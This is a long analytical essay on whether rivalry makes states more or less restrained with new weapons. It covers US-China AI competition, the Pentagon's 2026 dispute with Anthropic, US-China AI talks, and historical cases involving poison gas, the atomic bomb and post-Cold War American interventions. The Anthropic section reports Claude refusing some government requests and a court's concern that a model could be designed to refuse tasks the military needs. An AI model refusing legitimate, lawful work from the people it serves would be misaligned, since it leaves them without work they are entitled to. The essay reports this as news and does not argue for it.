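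American and Chinese developers pretrain on much the same, mostly Western, material, though some people believe that a surveillance state with more than a billion people must have more data to train on. Developers use raw text mainly in pretraining, and they take most of it from the public internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. The big Chinese apps don't let outsiders collect their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other.

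Raw data is also becoming less important. SemiAnalysis, a research company, estimates that pretraining's share of the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to reason and carry out tasks, rose from about 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised exercises, which are hard to make from street-camera recordings. Qian reports that the Chinese industry that makes such exercises is at a very early stage.

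She concludes that the worry about China is more psychological than technical. If she is right, further chip controls might widen the US lead without making anyone in Washington more willing to slow AI development.

### What the benchmarks might miss

People who still worry can reply that model scores are the wrong measure. A country gets rich or wins wars with AI by using it in factories, drones and offices, and a slightly worse model in wide use may achieve more than a better one that few people use. According to the Lowy Institute's *Catching up and pulling ahead* (2026), the commission that advises the US Congress on China's economy and security challenged the belief that the United States has a decisive lead in the most important technologies and industries in its 2025 report. This doesn't contradict Epoch, because the commission and Epoch are measuring different things.

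Benchmarks also show only how long China took to match earlier American models, and a new method could make that irrelevant. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one about four months later. Few people outside China had expected this so soon, and a government might reasonably want some margin against another surprise.

However, surprises are more likely to come from companies that can run more experiments. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, who sees little reason to expect companies with fewer chips to make discoveries faster. When Chinese developers do discover something, American developers can copy it.

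The point about factories is harder to answer, and Bauschard makes a similar one about energy and alliances. But factories are an odd reason to refuse limits on the most advanced models. If China's advantage is in manufacturing, building a stronger model sooner won't remove it, and delaying that model for safety tests won't make China's factories better. If officials count factories, electricity and possible surprises as part of the race, no lead in models could be large enough to satisfy them.

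### The missile gap

The United States has previously acted on the belief that it was behind a rival when it was actually ahead. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" and won the presidency. In September 1961, after satellite photographs arrived, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

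The build-up continued after the correction, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. But better information may have made the build-up smaller, since Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, turned down Air Force requests for many more.

In 1960 many Americans wrongly thought they were behind in missiles, whereas today's officials know they are ahead in AI and fear losing the lead. Satellite photographs could correct a wrong count of launchers, but they can't settle how large a lead is enough. They would also be less help with AI, because they can't show how good an unreleased model is.

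### Limits on military AI

Military policy may be a better test than general talk about regulation, because governments would fear a rival most in military matters. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive from 2012, when few people thought of China as a close competitor in AI. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before the armed forces use them. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 and kept the requirement for human judgment.

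The directive doesn't depend on what other countries do, so it is some evidence that restraint comes from inside a country. It is also fairly lenient. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

The United States has become less willing to make such promises with others. It supported the statements from the 2023 and 2024 international summits on responsible military AI, while China supported only the 2023 one. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

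That explanation would fit the view that rivalry reduces restraint, and the timing is consistent with it. On the Arena leaderboard, the American lead over China fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, so it is hard to separate the effect of a closer rival from that of a new president.

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, a week before DeepSeek's model shook the markets. His party had promised to do so the previous summer, so a sudden fear of DeepSeek can't explain the decision. His supporters had also objected to the order on other grounds, including free speech, though they already saw AI as a contest with China.

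A year later, the Pentagon openly gave rivalry as its reason. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and told the armed forces to build on their existing lead. He considered moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Besides setting the 30-day deadline for deploying new models, he told officials to write contracts that allow "any lawful use" of the AI the Pentagon buys.

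In this case, a government that believed it was ahead aimed to extend its lead. Nothing in the strategy suggests a point at which the lead would be large enough for the government to slow down.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The demand for any lawful use soon led to a fight with Anthropic. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models weren't reliable enough to make decisions about killing people, while the Pentagon objected to a private company dictating how the military operates.

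Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry. In February he instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day and said it contained similar protections.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation and wrote that if the Pentagon was worried, it "could just stop using Claude". The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran at the time. Lin made her ruling permanent on August 27. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier,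 but it couldn't tell other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on September 25 that the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

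The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case mainly concerns malicious adversaries, while the one in Washington covers anyone able to disrupt how a system works. It adds that Claude had refused some government requests, including some involving threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence.

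The appeals court accepted reasons about reliability and who is in control, and didn't rest its decision on a race with China. Hegseth's strategy had rested on that race, so rivalry may explain why the Pentagon hurried to get unrestricted models. Rivalry explains the surveillance part of the dispute much less well, since watching Americans does little to help the Pentagon keep up with the Chinese armed forces.

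Competition from China did not help restrain the government in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and people who think rivals keep power in check would expect little help from a foreign competitor. Anthropic's domestic rivals arguably made the government less restrained, because the Pentagon could punish one supplier and buy from another. But if Anthropic had been the only supplier, Hegseth might have been more tempted to carry out his threat to compel it. The courts limited the punishment but didn't tell the Pentagon what it could use AI for.

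### Negotiating with China from in front

The Trump administration began discussing AI limits with China while it was fighting Anthropic over them. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of AI talks in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. He and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese text calls it AI.

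Trump hasn't applied the same approach at home. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States would oppose attempts to stifle it. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he opposed "robust regulation", but Fox News, quoted in Ta Nea's *Τραμπ κατά διεθνών περιορισμών στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), reports the phrase as "globalist regulation". Someone who objects only to foreign control could still accept American rules. Ta Nea's own Greek translation also refers to rules from globalist institutions, which makes "globalist" the more likely wording.

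Trump met Xi the same day. Afterwards Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major operations by itself. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and wouldn't be affected by it. In the same interview he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

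This is the clearest limit on military AI that the Trump administration has accepted, and it did so jointly with its main rival, but the limit is vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it. A human might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on weapons. It also notes that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends that idea to more kinds of operation, but it commits the Pentagon to little beyond what its own directive already asks for.

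The Chinese government welcomes talks about safety but not American efforts to stay ahead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had issued its rule on renting computers abroad, and according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), two Chinese ministries objected. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which quotes him, also calls three-way nuclear weapons negotiations unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China might also call an agreement to slow AI unfair if it kept Chinese companies in second place.

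Trump's remarks on November 20 fit Cui's description. He said the two countries could work together on safeguards, that the United States was first and China second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins".

Experts disagree about whether the American lead has helped the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence that he is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve them. People who blame rivalry for haste would predict this, although Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Both could be right, in which case a bigger lead might make talks easier for Washington by making it more confident,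 and easier for Beijing if China gave up hope of winning. But China might decide to resist instead, as Bauschard fears.

The United States and China set the next round of talks for November 27, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most details of the incident hotline are still undecided. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Under the California and New York laws, such reports go only to state officials. For the hotline to work, the federal government would probably need a national reporting rule, which would be a small limit on American companies adopted because of a rival.

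## How states used new weapons against enemies who could not reply

No government has yet had an AI capability that its enemies clearly couldn't answer, but some have had weapons like that. If fear of retaliation restrains governments, we would expect them to use a new weapon only on enemies who can't hit back with it. Poison gas and the atomic bomb are fairly good tests of this, because the same countries sometimes faced both kinds of enemy within a few years. The bomb is also close to a direct test of how losing a competitor affects restraint, because the Americans began building it to get there before Germany, which turned out not to be making a serious attempt.

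### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs in the wartime Manhattan Project. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the work, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Compton had no intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones, and his fear also helped him argue for speeding up his own programme. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and continued small-scale research into reactors.

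The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he wouldn't treat the question as settled while any doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

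The clearest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies across Europe to learn what German physicists had done. In November 1944 they captured papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called these "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Wellerstein finds that Goudsmit was less certain at the time and wanted further checks. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the Germans' materials and captured their scientists.

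Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team and left at the end of 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he explains that he had wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, so his work no longer had a purpose. Wellerstein says Rotblat was the only scientist to leave. The colleagues he talked to most often said they stayed because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others wanted to end the war with Japan quickly or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these were the scientists with a conscience, and that most of the rest were happy to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

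Rotblat's departure had little chance of changing anyone's mind. The laboratory's intelligence chief showed Rotblat's superior a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying. Rotblat easily disproved the accusations, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, and they agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The Manhattan Project didn't slow down after Germany surrendered. Its scientists tested a bomb ten weeks later, on July 16, 1945, and American planes dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9.

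### Why the work went on

The simplest explanation is that the United States was still at war with Japan. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had discussed with President Roosevelt the possible use of the bomb against Japan in June 1943. In September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use it on Japan after careful thought. American leaders were therefore already considering Japan as a target before they learned that Germany had dropped out of the race, and by 1945 they were preparing to invade Japan's home islands.

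Japan had no atomic bomb and couldn't bomb American cities, so the American decision to use the bomb there fits the idea that leaders attack when they needn't fear a reply. But American officials had also been ready to risk a reply. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald writes that they had long expected to use any available bomb on Germany, the one country they thought might have its own. If that is right, Japan's weakness made the attack safer but doesn't explain why it happened.

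Tannenwald describes the choice to bomb Japan as almost a "nondecision", the result of a process that had begun years earlier. By 1945 the bomb project had cost about $2 billion. That March James Byrnes, a senior adviser to Roosevelt, warned him that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it produced nothing. Anyone who objected, as some scientists did, had to persuade people who assumed that the bombing would go ahead. In June a group in Chicago proposed alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan, and in July about 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, which never reached President Truman.

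The moral barrier was also low. American bombers had killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, more than the 70,000 to 80,000 who died immediately at Hiroshima. William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) that senior officials thought of the bomb mainly as a huge explosive and didn't know about its other dangers, such as radiation poisoning.

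Some people were already thinking about the next rival. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat wrote this down some four decades later and admitted he wasn't sure of the exact words. The Alsos team also behaved as though a new contest had begun. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, it entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and took away a significant part of the world's radium without telling the Soviets.

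The historian Gar Alperovitz has argued that impressing the Soviet Union was a major reason for bombing Japan. Most historians treat this as a secondary benefit, and the war is enough to explain why the United States finished the bomb and used it. Rivalry with the Soviet Union better explains why the United States kept making bombs after Japan surrendered.

This history suggests that a developer may not slow down when its main competitor drops out. American leaders had several months to reconsider, and there is no known evidence that any of them thought seriously about pausing. But unlike most AI developers, they were fighting a war, and a pause would have delayed a weapon they hoped would end it.

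Truman's order on August 10 to halt further atomic bombing does suggest restraint. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) quotes him telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Japan still had no means of reply. However, it had offered that day to surrender on one condition, and Groves didn't expect the next bomb to be ready for about a week, so Truman gave up very little by ordering the halt.

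### Poison gas

Both sides used poison gas in the First World War. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, many countries promised not to use it again, though several reserved the right to do so if an enemy used it first.

Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, but from December 1935 its aircraft bombed and sprayed Ethiopia with mustard gas, injuring soldiers and villagers. Ethiopia had no gas of its own, few masks and hardly any aircraft. The Italian government called the attacks a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but the sanctions did not cover oil, and Italy won the war in May 1936.

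Japan used gas many times in China between 1937 and 1945. It had signed the Geneva Protocol without ratifying it, and Chinese troops had very little protection and no gas to retaliate with. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan continued. Japanese use appears to have declined later in the war, and Japan never used gas on a large scale against American forces. This is some of the best evidence that the threat of retaliation matters, because the same army, with the same weapons, treated two enemies differently. It isn't conclusive, since Japan was also losing the war by the time its use of gas declined.

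Germany and the Western Allies both had large stocks of gas but never used it against each other's forces. The Germans had also invented nerve agents, which the Allies didn't have. According to postwar accounts, Hitler asked in 1943 whether to use them. Otto Ambros, a chemist who managed their production, told him that the Allies could probably make more than Germany could. Ambros was wrong, but his belief may have been enough to deter an attack. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider attacking German cities with gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate.

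The Nazi government had no moral objection to gas. It used gas in its camps to murder millions of people, most of them Jews, who couldn't defend themselves or retaliate.

The evidence so far supports the view that rivals keep power in check, but the United States is harder to explain. It hadn't ratified the Geneva Protocol. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Japan could have replied with gas mainly against Chinese or American troops in Asia. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested using gas on Japanese soldiers holding out in isolated positions, whom American troops were already killing with flame-throwers. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) mentions this as an example of how little logic there can be in treating one weapon as worse than another.

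The United States never used gas on those soldiers, but that August it dropped atomic bombs on two of their cities. Japan was no better able to answer a nuclear attack than a gas attack. The United States treated the two weapons differently partly because officials expected the bomb to end the war and gas only to help win battles. The weapons also had different reputations. Roosevelt had publicly condemned gas in 1943 and promised not to use it first, but nobody had yet made a comparable promise about the bomb. Tannenwald reports that Groves and the War Department later tried to play down radiation sickness, apparently because they worried that people would compare the bomb to poison gas.

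### Legro's tests

Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* examines why enemies in the Second World War sometimes kept to limits. It compares three practices that governments had singled out as inhumane before the war: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing civilians, and gas. In September 1939 Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid all three. The limits on submarines and bombing soon collapsed, but the limit on gas lasted throughout the war.

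He tested three explanations by comparing what each predicted with what each country did. If governments act on military advantage, they should keep a limit only when breaking it would leave them worse off. If international rules matter, the clearest and best-established rules should last longest. His own explanation was organisational culture, meaning the shared beliefs of a navy, army or air force about the right way to fight. He judged these beliefs mainly from plans, exercises and internal documents, so that he wasn't inferring a service's culture from what it later did.

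A 1936 agreement clearly required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship. But the German navy had come to see submarines as a way to cut off enemy trade, and it pressed for looser limits from the start. The British navy was built around battleships and thought of submarines mainly as a threat to warships. As Legro's theory predicts, Germany broke the rules within months, while British submarines mostly kept to them until April 1940.

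Britain was keener than Germany on strategic bombing. The Royal Air Force had long believed that it could win a war by bombing the enemy's industry and breaking its morale, whereas the German air force put more emphasis on supporting the army. Britain began bombing industrial targets in Germany in May 1940, although Germany had a larger air force and could hit back. This fits poorly with the idea that fear of retaliation restrains states.

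Neither army liked gas, which was hard to control and didn't suit the fast-moving campaigns German officers wanted to fight. Legro argues that both armies had therefore neglected to build it into their plans and were glad not to use it.

He also looked at accidents, because they can start an escalation that neither side wants. On the first day of the war between Britain and Germany, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against orders. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. By contrast, when a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in December 1943, the gas killed dozens of people and the Allies kept the cause secret.

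Legro considers three other explanations for why only some accidents escalate and finds that they predict the events poorly. If the confusion of war causes escalation, accidents should be most dangerous where operations are most complicated. If each side fears a surprise attack, escalation should be most likely where striking first brings an advantage. If armed forces always want freedom to use every weapon, they should treat any accident as an excuse to escalate. Instead, a service that likes a weapon tends to blame the enemy for an accident and stress the benefits of escalating, while one that dislikes the weapon tends to accept that the accident was a mistake.

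In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (1996), Legro calls these "least likely" cases for his theory. Most scholars would expect a government fighting for survival to care about military advantage and ignore the habits of its armed forces. If those habits matter even then, they probably also matter when a government is in less danger.

Critics have answered that culture may not be a separate cause. The German navy favoured submarines partly because it couldn't match Britain's battleships, and Britain turned to bombing when it had few other ways to attack Germany. The political scientist Michael Desch argued in 1998 that cultural theories like Legro's can add to explanations based on power but can't replace them. Gas is a particularly weak test of one theory against the other. Each side could retaliate and neither army wanted to use it, so both theories predict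 restraint.

Richard Price, who has written a history of the ban on chemical weapons, objects instead that armies were unprepared for gas partly because so many people found it disgusting. Tannenwald similarly says that, with nuclear weapons, a lack of readiness can result from an earlier taboo. If they are right, some of what Legro credits to military culture began as a moral objection.

British plans also show that a service that dislikes a weapon may still use it when desperate. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, the head of the British army proposed using gas on the landing beaches, and Churchill was willing. The bombing and submarine campaigns are more convincing evidence that an organisation that believes in a weapon will push to use it even against an enemy who can reply.

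### Four years with the only bomb

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. During those years it quarrelled bitterly with the Soviet Union over Germany, Iran and eastern Europe, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States could have attacked without fear of a nuclear reply but did not.

The United States had fewer atomic bombs than most people supposed. It had about 9 in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. Early in this period none was ready for use, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a group of senior American officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial output by 30% to 40%. They didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender.

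The Soviet Union could also retaliate without a bomb of its own. Its army was much larger than the Western forces left in Europe after most American soldiers had gone home. The same officers concluded that the atomic attack wouldn't stop Soviet troops from advancing into western Europe. These years are therefore a poor test of what a country does when its enemy can't reply. They are a better example of Bauschard's complaint that people judge a lead by one technology and forget the rival's other strengths.

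Some people wanted the United States to act before other countries had atomic weapons. In January 1946 Groves wrote that, if Americans were realistic, they would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to build such weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. But officials thought they had plenty of time. As late as July 1949, American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

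A major review of American strategy in April 1950 rejected preventive war, partly because most Americans would find it unacceptable and partly because it probably wouldn't work. General Matthew Ridgway stated the moral objection more strongly in 1954, writing that preventive war would be "contrary to every principle" on which the country was founded. It is hard to know how much these objections would have mattered if the generals had been confident of a quick victory.

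Truman had his own doubts about using the bomb again, but he didn't rule it out. In 1946 he gave a civilian commission custody of the bombs and refused to hand them to the armed forces. He later explained that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it kills women, children and unarmed people. But his defence secretary, James Forrestal, recorded him saying during the 1948 Berlin crisis that he would use it again if he had to.

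The public put little pressure on Truman to hold back. Tannenwald cites surveys taken soon after the war in which about 86% of Americans approved of the bombing of Japan, and she finds that the public wasn't much troubled by atomic weapons for the next five years. On her account, the taboo against using nuclear weapons began to emerge in the 1950s. The taboo can't explain much about the years of the monopoly, but Truman's decisions during those years helped to create it. So did the United Nations, which in 1948 put atomic bombs in a new category of weapons of mass destruction, alongside chemical and biological weapons.

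### Korea and the taboo

The Korean War is a better test. By 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had tested one but had little ability to strike America, and North Korea and China had none. When Chinese troops entered the war that November, the Americans faced a possible defeat.

Truman's advisers repeatedly discussed using the atomic bomb in Korea but decided against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to save the stockpile for a war in Europe. They saw few good targets in Korea, though other generals disagreed, and they worried that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. In April 1951 Ridgway received authority to use atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. President Eisenhower considered using them in 1953 to break the stalemate.

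Public opinion abroad had become a serious obstacle by then. A State Department official warned that even if an atomic attack achieved no more than ordinary bombing, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". When Truman let slip at a press conference that he was considering the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Some officials also objected on moral grounds. Dean Rusk, who handled Asian affairs at the State Department, opposed using the bomb and later said that destroying Chinese cities would have left Americans with guilt for generations.

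Tannenwald concludes that the Americans held back partly because they had begun to think of the bomb as a different kind of weapon. *Containing the Atom*, an essay about the American official Paul Nitze, presents her theory alongside a rival one, a "tradition of non-use". According to this rival theory, leaders refrain from using the bomb mainly to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent, whether or not they think using it is wrong.

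The taboo also depended partly on the Soviet Union. American officials cared about foreign opinion partly because they would need allies in a war against the Soviets. The Soviet government, which was far behind in nuclear weapons, also campaigned against them. It repeatedly proposed a ban at the United Nations, and a petition organised by the communist-led World Peace Council in 1950 quickly gathered 500 million signatures, according to Tannenwald. A rival can therefore restrain the leading state by making a weapon shameful to use, even when it can't respond with the same weapon. Without the Soviet Union, the United States would have had less to lose by ignoring the protests.

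But the restraint survived in wars where nobody was likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald lists the American wars in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991, the British war in the Falklands and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. She also notes that small countries attacked nuclear powers several times, which suggests that they didn't expect a nuclear reply. The restraint covered only nuclear weapons, though. In Korea alone, the United States dropped about 635,000 tons of conventional bombs.

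| Weapon and target | Could the enemy reply with the same weapon? | Used? | What best explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Italy on Ethiopia | No | Yes | No fear of a reply |
| Gas, Japan on China | No, until the US threat of 1942 | Yes | No fear of a reply at first |
| Gas, Germany and the Western Allies on each other | Yes | No | Fear of a reply, and armies that disliked gas |
| Gas, United States on Japan in 1945 | Only weakly | No | Gas's reputation and Roosevelt's promise |
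| Atomic bomb, United States on Japan | No | Yes | The war and the project's momentum |
| Atomic bomb, United States on the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | No | Few bombs and the Soviet army |
| Atomic bomb, United States in Korea | Barely | No | Military doubts, allies and the new taboo |

No state in the table used a weapon on an enemy who could readily reply with the same one. When the enemy couldn't, some states used the weapon and others didn't. A rival's ability to retaliate therefore seems to be a good reason for restraint, but not the only one. However, the list is small and selective, and British bombing in 1940 shows that states will sometimes accept retaliation.

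### How AI capabilities differ

Some military uses of AI would work much like these older weapons. If an army sent thousands of autonomous drones against a city, everyone would know, and the victim would probably know whom to blame. A cyberattack can be much harder to trace. Around 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never publicly admitted responsibility. They weren't at war with Iran, which then had little ability to reply in kind.

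Iran soon developed the ability to launch cyberattacks. American prosecutors have accused Iranians working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard of disrupting the websites of dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013. Retaliation can therefore restrain cyberattacks too, but only if the victim can detect the attack and identify the attacker. An AI system that helped an attacker hide would weaken this restraint even if the victim were a powerful country.

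Secrecy also makes a taboo harder to establish. The nuclear taboo grew out of photographs and reports from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also depends on a clear line between use and non-use, whereas breaking into a power company's network may be spying, preparation for an attack or the attack itself. The United Nations' 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers future weapons as destructive as the atomic bomb, but most harmful uses of AI would be far less destructive. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo may have made other weapons seem more acceptable by comparison.

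Governments also have more everyday uses for AI than for bombs or gas. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using one in war, but an intelligence agency with a model that finds software flaws will want to use it every day. Legro's findings are worrying because breaking into foreign networks is already part of these agencies' work. If he is right that organisations push to use weapons that suit their way of working, the agencies are unlikely to become more cautious when a rival falls behind.

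## What changed when the Soviet Union fell

In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into 15 countries, and the United States lost the only rival that matched its military power. Leading states have rarely lost such a rival without fighting it. The American constitution, political parties and armed forces stayed in place, which makes it easier to see what the loss itself changed.

The United States still had some reason to fear retaliation, because Russia inherited most of the Soviet nuclear weapons and could have destroyed American cities. But Russia was poor and could do little for a smaller country that got into a fight with the Americans. Political scientists call this situation unipolarity, meaning that one state has no military equal. Many date it from 1989 or 1990, because the Soviet Union had let its eastern European allies go by then.

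### Time at war

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro expected an unrivalled power to fight weaker states, and he compared how much time great powers had spent in wars between states. From 1816 to 1945, when there were several great powers, they were at war 18% of the time on average. The figure was 16% from 1946 to 1989, when he counts only the United States and the Soviet Union, and 59% from 1990 to 2011, when he counts only the United States.

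That 59% is 13 years out of 22. The United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 and Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, then fought in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003 to 2010. Eleven of the 13 years therefore came after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The Cold War figure is an average for the United States and the Soviet Union, which makes the contrast look bigger than it was for the United States. Monteiro's three Cold War conflicts are probably Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Hungary. If so, the United States was at war in about 13 of those 44 years, or 30%. His total is also too small to include the Soviet war in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989, presumably because the data don't class it as a war between states. Adding it would raise the average from 16% to about 28%.

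The United States was at war in two years of the 1990s, less than its Cold War average for a decade. But it entered wars more often, with two in that decade compared with two in the previous 44 years. These numbers are very small and leave out a lot of fighting. The American Conservative points out that American aircraft regularly bombed Iraq between 1991 and 2003 while enforcing no-fly zones.

### Interventions of every size

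The best source on smaller operations is the Military Intervention Project. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) describes almost 400 American interventions between 1776 and 2019. These include threats and displays of force, so sending an aircraft carrier towards a country as a warning can count.

According to Tufts Now (2023), more than 200 of these interventions took place after 1945. There were 114 after 1989, including 72 from 2000 onwards. That leaves roughly 90 during the Cold War, or about two a year, and 42 in the 1990s, or about four a year.

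| Measure | 1946–89 | 1990s | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wars between states that the US entered | 2 in 44 years | 2 in 10 years | 2 in 12 years |
| Share of years the US was at war | About 30% | 20% | 92% |
| US interventions of all kinds per year | About 2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The first two rows use Monteiro's list of wars and stop in 2011, while the last uses Kushi and Toft's data and stops in 2019. Together they suggest that the United States began to intervene more often as soon as the Soviet Union fell, but did not spend far more time at war until after 2001.

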